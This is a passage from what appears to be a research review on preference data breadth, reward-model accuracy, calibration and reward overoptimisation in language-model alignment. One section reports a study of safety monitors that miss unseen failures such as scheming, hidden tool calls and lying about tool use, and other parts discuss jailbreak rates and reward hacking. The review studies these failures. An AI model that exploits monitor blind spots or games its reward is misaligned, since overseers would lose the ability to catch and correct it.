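Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were learning to recognise the source of an answer rather than what made it safe. To find out how easy that would be, they trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Such a classifier scores an answer by multiplying each of its features by a fixed weight and adding up the results. It can detect differences in style, but it can't analyse a complicated argument about harm.

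The classifier's scores on the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 for preferred answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. On pairs from a single model, the scores overlapped a good deal. If a simple classifier can separate the answers almost perfectly, a large language model presumably can too, and the DPO loss will reward it for doing so.

However, data that were harder to separate did not always produce safer models. Across all models and datasets, jailbreak rates were lowest when the classifier's loss was intermediate. A very low loss means that surface cues are enough to identify the winning answer. A very high loss may mean that the two answers hardly differ in safety or that the labels contradict each other, which leaves the model little to learn from. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting data that are too easy to separate than for confirming that data are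 good.

It remains unclear which cue the model used. Wang and colleagues started with a run that had a 51% jailbreak rate, in which people's preferred answers from the dataset were ranked above the model's own, and removed one possible cue at a time. The rate was 49% when they matched the answers' average lengths, 53% when they used only pairs with equal relevance scores, and 60% when they removed odd formatting. With only 100 test prompts, the smaller changes could easily be chance. The model may have used a subtler cue, or the unchecked labels may have caused much of the harm.

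Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why a fixed pair of sources is so risky. Suppose one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one. Take any feature that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' answers that have it. Someone who looked only at this feature, and guessed when it didn't separate the answers, would identify the preferred answer with accuracy

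$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 70% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's have bullet points, that difference alone gives 70% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference remains.

With a pool of models, the difference is an average over many pairs, and much of it cancels out if the model that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses. But it isn't enough for the difference to cancel across the whole dataset. If bullet points favour the preferred answer by 60 percentage points in mathematics and the rejected one by 60 points in coding, they predict nothing overall but still give 80% accuracy within each subject, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from coding.

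Curci and colleagues tested this on general abilities. They trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on a preference dataset with answers written by many models and ranked by an AI judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. They then replaced the answers with ones from a single larger model and a single smaller one, always preferring the larger model's. Averaged over several such pairs, the score fell by 0.1 points. Taking answers from more than two models, still without a judge, made up some of the difference for most of the models they trained, so the judge didn't account for all of it.

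The formula fits the broad pattern in *More is Less*. When one model writes both answers under the same conditions, their source can't reveal which is preferred. A fixed pair of sources does reveal it, and a pool of sources reveals it partly. But *Icon²* (2025) warns that a single model can create the same kind of cue if it is asked to be helpful for the preferred answers and unhelpful for the rejected ones, or if the two are sampled at different temperatures. Using a single source also doesn't remove the judge's own biases. If the reward model favors long answers, length will predict the label whichever model wrote them.

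### Variety that lowers quality

Some variety in preference data is noise, and removing it can improve a reward model. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons and measured the gap between the rewards it gave the two responses in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. The gaps in this filtered data were larger on average and varied less.

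Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that most datasets have one label for each pair, although judges would often disagree if many of them saw it. Let $p$ be the chance that a judge prefers the answer labelled as preferred, and $\Delta$ the gap between the two rewards. Lin and colleagues compare the loss computed from single labels with the loss that many labels would give, and derive a mean squared difference of

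$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p] - 1)^2\big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

The bracket shrinks when judges agree strongly and to a similar degree on every pair, as they do when preferences are large and consistent. But strong agreement also widens the reward gaps, which increases the second factor. With a well-fitted reward model, the product is about 0.026 if every $p$ is 0.6 and about 0.048 if every $p$ is 0.9. The formula therefore doesn't justify preferring clear-cut pairs, and the case for the filter rests on the experiments.

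The results were fairly encouraging. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers to held-out prompts with the dataset's preferred answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the policies' answers. For the filtered and random subsets, the table gives the best result among several sizes.

| Model | All data | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
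| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Much of the gain may come from removing bad labels. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the pairs again, it agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, but 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Because the filter raised the average gap and reduced the variation together, we can't tell from this experiment whether consistency helps by itself. Results also got worse when the team kept less than about half the data, which the team suggests happened because the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

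The reward models trained on filtered data ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as the others, but with larger gaps between the scores, which implied a higher accuracy than they had. Greater confidence from more uniform data accompanied better policies here, although the warning suggests it should accompany worse ones.

Adding variety to the training answers can also make a model perform worse. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several answers to each of 60,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on the pairs. When they asked the model to make its answers different from one another, the answers' average reward fell. After training on them, the model won 21.4% of comparisons with GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, down from 24.4% before DPO. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 made the answers more random and lowered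 the win rate slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%.

But the main result of *SIMPLEMIX* supports a better kind of variety. Training on an equal mixture of the model's own answers and answers from a pool of other models gave a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the model's own answers alone and 27.9% for the pool alone. The model's own answers worked better for mathematics and coding, and the pool worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi didn't test safety, so their result doesn't contradict the jailbreak rates in *More is Less*, but it is evidence against a general rule that models should learn only from their own answers.

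Other research on DPO also supports this view. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites evidence that relying too heavily on a model's own answers can make training unstable, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) concludes that the best source of answers changes during alignment training.

### Sources are not situations

A defender of the warning can reply that most of these studies varied who wrote the answers but not the situations the feedback covered. Wang and colleagues used the same 10,000 prompts for every method in their main safety experiment, so their results do not show whether a wider range of prompts would have made the models safer, or whether prompt variety helps a reward model.

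The defender can also cite the GPT-4o result as support. GPT-4o's answer wins every comparison, so "write like GPT-4o" is a shortcut that always matches the label. To distinguish this shortcut from safety, the data would need a pair in which GPT-4o's answer is less safe and loses. They contain no such pair, just as the CoinRun training levels contained no coin away from the right-hand end. Adding GPT-4o brought in a new source but also made the source predict the label. Using a pool of sources with a judge weakens that link, because every source sometimes loses.

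The GPT-4o run shows that having many sources of feedback isn't reassuring when the score looks too good. It doesn't contradict the warning as a formal claim, because the warning is about narrower feedback and the run with the better score had more sources.

Safety training with stock refusals fits the warning better. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, varying the type of answer to the harmful ones. Models learned to repeat a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on new harmful prompts. Answers that explained the particular harm were more varied and closer to what the model would naturally write, and models didn't memorize them in the same way.

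| Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests | Fixed refusals | Explained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful after safety training | 42% | 35% |
| Harmful after 10,000 more harmless examples | 80% | 61% |

Fixed refusals were very easy to learn and did worse on both measures, which is consistent with the warning. The experiment also supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation to train on text close to the model's own. Taking all the answers from one source can therefore be good for safety even though repeating one answer is bad for it, and this difference is hard to express with a single measure of breadth. However, the explained answers only slowed the loss of safety.

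If people call a dataset narrow whenever it turns out to contain a shortcut, the warning about narrow data can never be wrong, but it also can't help a developer decide anything beforehand. To be useful, the warning needs a measure of breadth that developers can take before they know how the model behaves. The classifier test is such a measure, but it detects a giveaway rather than counting variety.

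Even so, two of the results don't fit the warning well. GPT-4o judged all six models less safe when they learned from the 11-model pool than when they learned from their own answers, although the prompts were the same and no single source in the pool always won. Perhaps a model learns safety best from answers it might have written, or perhaps stronger models won often enough for their style to remain a useful cue. Wang and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations.

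Filtering by reward gap is closer to a direct counterexample, because training on less varied comparisons produced more confident reward models and better policies. But the filter removes the pairs of responses that the first reward model scored most closely, which could include rare cases where a shortcut and the intended goal conflict. Lin and colleagues measured win rates on held-out prompts from the same dataset, which might not reveal that loss. They also tested for sycophancy and other risky tendencies, and the reward models trained on filtered data did somewhat better overall, though the results fluctuated with the amount of data.

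### When the situations themselves vary

The reply about sources can't explain a study that varied the situations directly. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors, models that read another model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. They excluded seven kinds of failure from the training data, including jailbreaks, scheming and lying about the use of software tools. They then set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations and measured the share of unseen failures it caught.

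High accuracy on familiar cases again carried over poorly to new ones. A monitor based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but on average about 31% of those in the seven unseen categories.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more diverse training would help. For each kind of failure, they trained one monitor on the original data plus all six other kinds. Some kinds resemble each other, so an improvement might come from one similar kind instead of from diversity. To check for this, they also trained six monitors, each on the original data plus only one other kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the single monitor beats this group, it must have gained something from learning the kinds together.

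| Failure kept out of training | Original data only | Any of six monitors, each with one extra failure type | One monitor with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
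| Harmful, controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

For this model, learning all the categories together helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool calls, made little difference to most of the others and worsened results on jailbreaks. The team repeated the experiment with five other models from the Gemma and Qwen families. For all six models, the single monitor beat the group on scheming but did worse on controlling advice. On hidden tool calls, it did better for four models and worse for two.

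The comparison disadvantages diverse training, because the six monitors could each flag 1% of safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single monitor had to stay at 1%. The broader monitor caught more failures than the one trained on the original data in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and failure. How much broader training helped depended heavily on which failures it covered. Even with six additional categories, the Gemma 2 9B monitor missed 98% of the insecure code.

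Results from a monitor may not apply to policies, because learning to recognise misconduct differs from learning to avoid it. But Bakman and colleagues saw something similar in policies, where adding up to 4,000 varied safety examples did less for privacy than 50 examples on the right topic. Anthropic's small dataset of difficult advice also improved Claude's behaviour in quite different settings, which suggests that a narrow set of examples can have broad effects if it teaches the right thing.

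## The view that the training score says little either way

On a third view, the training score carries too little information to serve as a warning, whether developers watch the breadth of their data or the shortcuts in it. Rewards learned from different datasets are not in the same units, so they can't be compared directly. Reward-model accuracy can be compared, but it is only loosely related to how the trained policy turns out. If this view is right, a high score on narrow data doesn't predict better or worse alignment.

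### Rewards without a common unit

Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero point. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, so two runs could end with average rewards of 2 and 7 and produce models that behave identically.

Subtracting the starting model's reward removes the constants but not the effect of rater agreement. If a share $p$ of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between the two rewards is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 2.2 points ($\ln 9$) at 90% agreement but only 0.4 ($\ln 1.5$) at 60%.

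Suppose two developers work with the same prompt and the same starting model, which writes response A half the time and B the other half. Most of each developer's raters favour A, but the majorities differ in size. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policies are as follows.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | How often the trained policy writes A | Reward gained in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98.3% | 0.20 |
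| 90% | 2.20 | Practically always | 1.10 |

The like-minded raters produce more than five times the gain in reward, but both models almost always write A. They therefore behave about equally well on this prompt, whether A is a sound answer or flattery.

The policies are so similar because the usual objective exaggerates majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that with two possible responses, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is now the share of raters who prefer that response. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the 10th power or higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, if 80% of raters prefer a response, the best policy writes it 99.9999% of the time. Real training stops short of the best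 policy, so actual models will be less extreme.

Agreement among raters can still affect behaviour indirectly. The best policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so making the reward gaps 5.4 times as large has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 5.4. A run with like-minded raters can therefore move further from its starting model and may over-optimise. In that case, a larger reward would accompany worse behaviour. A developer could prevent this by raising $\beta$, without collecting broader feedback.

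*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing each response's reward with that of a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". The difference in reward gives the log-odds that raters would prefer the new response to the reference. But it reflects the preferences of one particular group of raters, and at high values it exaggerates small improvements. A response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time scores 2.3 points above one that beats it 99% of the time, although people would hardly notice the difference.

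A close fit to the raters' choices doesn't solve the problem either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent raters' habits, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, even where they would choose differently on reflection.

### Disagreement and calibration

The agreement formula assumes that the reward model has learned how raters split on each pair, but real reward models often haven't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear requests, and few came from mistakes. Yet standard reward models gave the pairs that divided raters reward gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed.

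How developers record the votes also changes the size of the gaps. On the high-agreement pairs in the first dataset, a reward model trained on majority votes gave the preferred response an average probability of 79%, while one trained on every individual vote gave it 67%. Those probabilities correspond to gaps of roughly 1.3 and 0.7 points, even though the same people judged the same responses. So a developer can't safely attribute larger rewards to narrower feedback, or even to like-minded raters, without knowing how the votes were recorded.

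Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of five preference datasets. When these models scored the same harmlessness comparisons, the average size and spread of their reward gaps differed considerably. The team then looked for a measure of quality that would take the size of the gaps into account and chose calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a reward model gives the preferred response a 90% chance on each of 100 pairs, it should be right on about 90 of them. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

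$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin and $N$ is the total. When Zeng and colleagues mixed the five datasets, larger reward models kept most of their accuracy, but calibration generally got worse. Reweighting the datasets during training to emphasise shared preferences reduced the calibration error. With Llama-2-7B, the error fell from 0.028 to 0.014 while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

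The team then had each reward model choose the best of four answers to each prompt and fine-tuned Alpaca on each model's choices. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the run with the better-calibrated reward model 45% of the time and those from the other run 32% of the time, and the rest were ties. The two reward models had the same accuracy but produced noticeably different policies.

Calibration itself probably didn't make the difference. Choosing the best of four answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Doubling every reward would change the calibration error without changing any choice, so the better-calibrated model must also have ranked some answers differently. A later study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found almost no correlation between calibration error and the quality of the resulting policy (0.17 for choosing among sampled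 answers and 0.06 for reinforcement learning). When Lin and colleagues filtered their preference data, the reward models became overconfident but the policies improved.

### Early studies of accuracy

Accuracy avoids the problem of units because it measures only whether the reward model puts responses in the right order. Developers could use accuracy to compare runs if it predicted the quality of the policy, but two studies from 2024 cast doubt on whether it does.

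Wen and colleagues made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured its improvement in gold reward as a share of the improvement from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 when the proxy picked the best of several sampled answers, and 0.61 with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

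The team called this relationship weak because reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. But the experiment was in some ways a favourable test for accuracy, because it added noise by flipping labels at random. Real raters share biases that can consistently push a policy in the wrong direction.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models to give relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models saved at different stages of training. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. But they evaluated the policies with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best of those used in training, so evaluation errors may explain some of the result.

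### Accurate but slow teachers

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation of how accuracy and results can come apart. Accuracy depends on the order of the rewards, but a policy also needs noticeable differences between them to learn quickly. Reward variance measures these differences among the responses that the policy is likely to write:

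$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Training makes a response more likely when its reward is above the policy's current average. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, none is far above average and the policy barely changes, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this minimum time tenfold.

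To test the theory, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and answer pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs and served as the gold reward. They also made a perfectly accurate but uninformative teacher by squeezing the gold rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The table shows three of the five mixtures and the two perfectly accurate teachers.

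| Teacher | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

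After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in proxy reward was 0.98, so a fast-rising training score mainly showed that the reward model gave the policy's answers widely spread scores. Variance also predicted the rise in gold reward fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83, whereas accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. That correlation is negative partly because the squeezed teacher was included, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

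The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model might clearly separate one policy's answers but give nearly equal rewards to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. One produced the highest reward variance and the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the best results. It also had the lowest score of the four on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test.

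### Newer benchmarks and larger comparisons

Later work shows that the value of a reward model's accuracy depends on how developers use the model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built mostly from new questions that real users had asked. In most of its categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The team also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B gave to each question in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

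Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy. Among the reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on the prompts used in PPO, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark led to about the same performance. Performance dropped sharply when the lineage or the prompts differed, even though some of those reward models were among the benchmark's top scorers. When picking from 16 answers, the reward model scores only responses that the starting model already writes, but PPO changes the responses, so errors that didn't matter at first can become important. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

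Other comparisons are even less favourable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

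Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide because it counts all errors equally. Ranking two bad answers in the wrong order does little harm if both score below the policy's current average, since training discourages both. An error can even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer had a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy was more likely to write the mediocre answer at the start, so it settled on that answer for a long time before finding the best one. When the proxy wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy reached the best answer without that delay.

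A version of accuracy that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted results better, but the correlations were still below 0.4. Another of the team's proofs shows that errors on answers the starting policy rarely writes also have little effect. But this guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because it then covers only answers that were exponentially rarer to begin with.

Watching the reward during training doesn't show whether the policy is getting better. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which do about equally well on three accuracy benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training a copy of the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

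### What a fixed test can still show

A defender of the warning can object that many of these comparisons vary the reward model's size, base model, data and training all at once. A developer choosing between two datasets can keep everything else the same and score both runs on the same test. The score then means the same thing for both runs, and might be informative even if it's useless for comparing unrelated models.

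There is some evidence for this. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models differed only in their training labels and were evaluated on the same test. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 were well above those that Shang and colleagues found for 13 more varied models. The choice of test also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF runs that used 17 reward models and started from the same policy. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while their accuracy on CARE, a benchmark better matched to the task, explained more than 60%.

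But a fixed test may be the wrong one, because it can favour the run whose training data is most like it. Razin and colleagues compared five reward models that differed only in their training data, and two accuracy tests ranked them in nearly opposite orders. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback came first on UltraFeedback answers and last on the policy's own. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward without doing what people want.

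If a run with narrower feedback scores higher on a broad, well-matched common test, the natural conclusion is that its feedback was better. More accurate reward models led to better policies in both Wen and colleagues' experiment and the CARE comparison. Malik and colleagues found the more usual pattern, in which broader feedback scores higher. They trained reward models on two preference datasets, separately and together, and the combined data gave the highest average score on their benchmark for every base model they tried.

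The warning makes more sense when the score is measured on the narrow data. In the emergent misalignment experiments, models that had a lower loss on the same harmful financial advice usually behaved worse elsewhere. The losses were comparable because every run used the same data. They were also informative, since a model that fit this data better was learning something bad. This is an exception to the claim that training scores provide little evidence about alignment, but it doesn't help a developer compare a narrow dataset with a broad one.

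Weak correlations across many models are also compatible with the warning. A higher score might go with better alignment after broad feedback and worse alignment after narrow feedback, and the two effects could cancel out when the models are pooled. The accuracy studies can't rule this out, because none of them varied breadth and score separately. They also measured gold reward or performance on ordinary tasks, and a reward model that predicts those well could still predict poorly how the policy behaves in unfamiliar situations.

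## How much optimisation a body of preference data can support

A more direct test than comparing accuracy scores is to keep optimising against a reward model and see when the gold reward stops rising. If the warning is right, the gold reward should stop rising earlier when feedback is narrow, so a high proxy reward is more likely to lie beyond that point. If breadth is the wrong thing to count, some kinds of variety should shift the point and others should not. If sceptics about training scores are right, the proxy reward should look much the same before and after it.

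### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI designed the experiment that later work builds on. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised against them, tracking both the smaller models' reward and the gold reward.

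They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite, which shifts the output by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted the gain in gold reward with two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

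Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient in the training objective.) The team proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it later predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\beta$ doubled and $\alpha$ stayed the same, the peak would come at a quarter of the KL divergence and reach half the height. In these terms, the warning is that narrower feedback raises $\beta$. The OpenAI team found that $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy got larger, but they didn't vary the breadth of the feedback.

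Their explanation of the curves does suggest how breadth could matter. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds an average of $\text{Var}(\text{gold})/(\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise}))$ points of gold reward, or half a point if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it. The gold reward falls only if the relation between the two rewards changes as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Narrow data would cause this kind of failure by leaving out the cases where a longer answer was worse.

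With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the team found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied less regularly with data size than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. This counts in favour of training scores, though all the comparisons came from one source.

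KL divergence doesn't measure optimisation equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence. Any limit stated in nats therefore applies to only one method.

### A ceiling set by the comparisons

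In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing law for data size. They treat alignment as a problem of selection. There is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes some responses admissible, meaning that they are candidate answers to it, and each response is admissible with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks an admissible response without any knowledge of rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy picks one after seeing the comparisons, and may differ from the starting policy by at most $K$ nats. Its average gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

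$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, first by the KL budget and then by the data. The budget bound uses a standard inequality: moving $K$ nats away from a policy that ignores rewards can raise the average reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

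In the data, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. All of the gain must therefore come from compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of those. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this bound gives the logarithm in the formula.

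The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes without raising the bound. The bound holds for noisy labels as well as exact ones. The team also proves that, with enough comparisons, some dataset and proxy come within a constant factor of the bound.

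### What narrower data would do to the ceiling

In the formula, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ represents how far what is learned from them generalises from one prompt to another. We can fix $M$ at 300,000, the largest number in the team's experiments, and vary $p$.

| $p$ | Compared responses that suit a prompt | Useful KL budget | Best-of-n equivalent | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
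| 1/1,000 | 600 | 6.4 nats | $n \approx 1{,}600$ | $3.6\sigma$ |
| 1/10,000 | 60 | 4.1 nats | $n \approx 165$ | $2.9\sigma$ |
| 1/100,000 | 6 | 1.9 nats | $n \approx 18$ | $2.0\sigma$ |

A developer who applied the first case's budget of 6.4 nats to the last case would use more than three times what the data could support. The ceiling depends only on the product $pM$, so restoring it to its original level would take 100 times as many comparisons, or 30 million. Doubling the data would raise the ceiling by $0.2\sigma$ in the first case and $0.3\sigma$ in the last.

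The formula does not prove the warning, because a low $p$ is not the same as narrow feedback. In the model, $p$ describes how prompts and responses are related, not how a developer collected the data. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that $p$ is stylised, and their experiments did not vary it. The model also gives every response the same chance of suiting the next prompt, so it cannot represent a case where the dataset is about cookery and the user asks a medical question.

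The proof does depend on another kind of breadth that developers control, the number of different responses compared. The figure of $2M$ responses assumes that none appears twice. If only $V$ different responses appear, the same argument gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+pV)}$. With 300,000 comparisons, a developer could compare 600,000 responses once each, or compare every pair among 775. At $p = 1/1{,}000$, the ceiling is $3.6\sigma$ for the first design and $1.1\sigma$ for the second.

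The wider design won't necessarily do better in practice, because a single comparison is poor evidence of how good a response is. To show that the ceiling can nearly be reached, the team uses a dataset of the second kind, with every pair compared. Their guarantee also requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons at $p = 1/1{,}000$. The gains in the table are therefore ceilings, and actual gains may be smaller.

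The model also counts against the warning in its simple form. The proxy in the team's proof scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. When a policy optimises such a proxy, the proxy reward and the gold reward rise by the same amount on average. The ceiling therefore applies to the training score as well, and data with a lower $p$ would produce a lower score and no over-optimisation.

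Real reward models are less conservative and can give high scores to responses unlike any in their training data. If the proxy reward rises by $3.6\sigma$, in the same units as the gold reward, but the data can support a rise of only $2.0\sigma$, at least $1.6\sigma$ of the rise does not reflect a real improvement. A better version of the warning may therefore be that a score is suspicious when it is higher than the data can support. But to apply it, a developer would need to put both rewards on a common scale and know $p$, which nobody has a method for measuring.

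### How well the law fits

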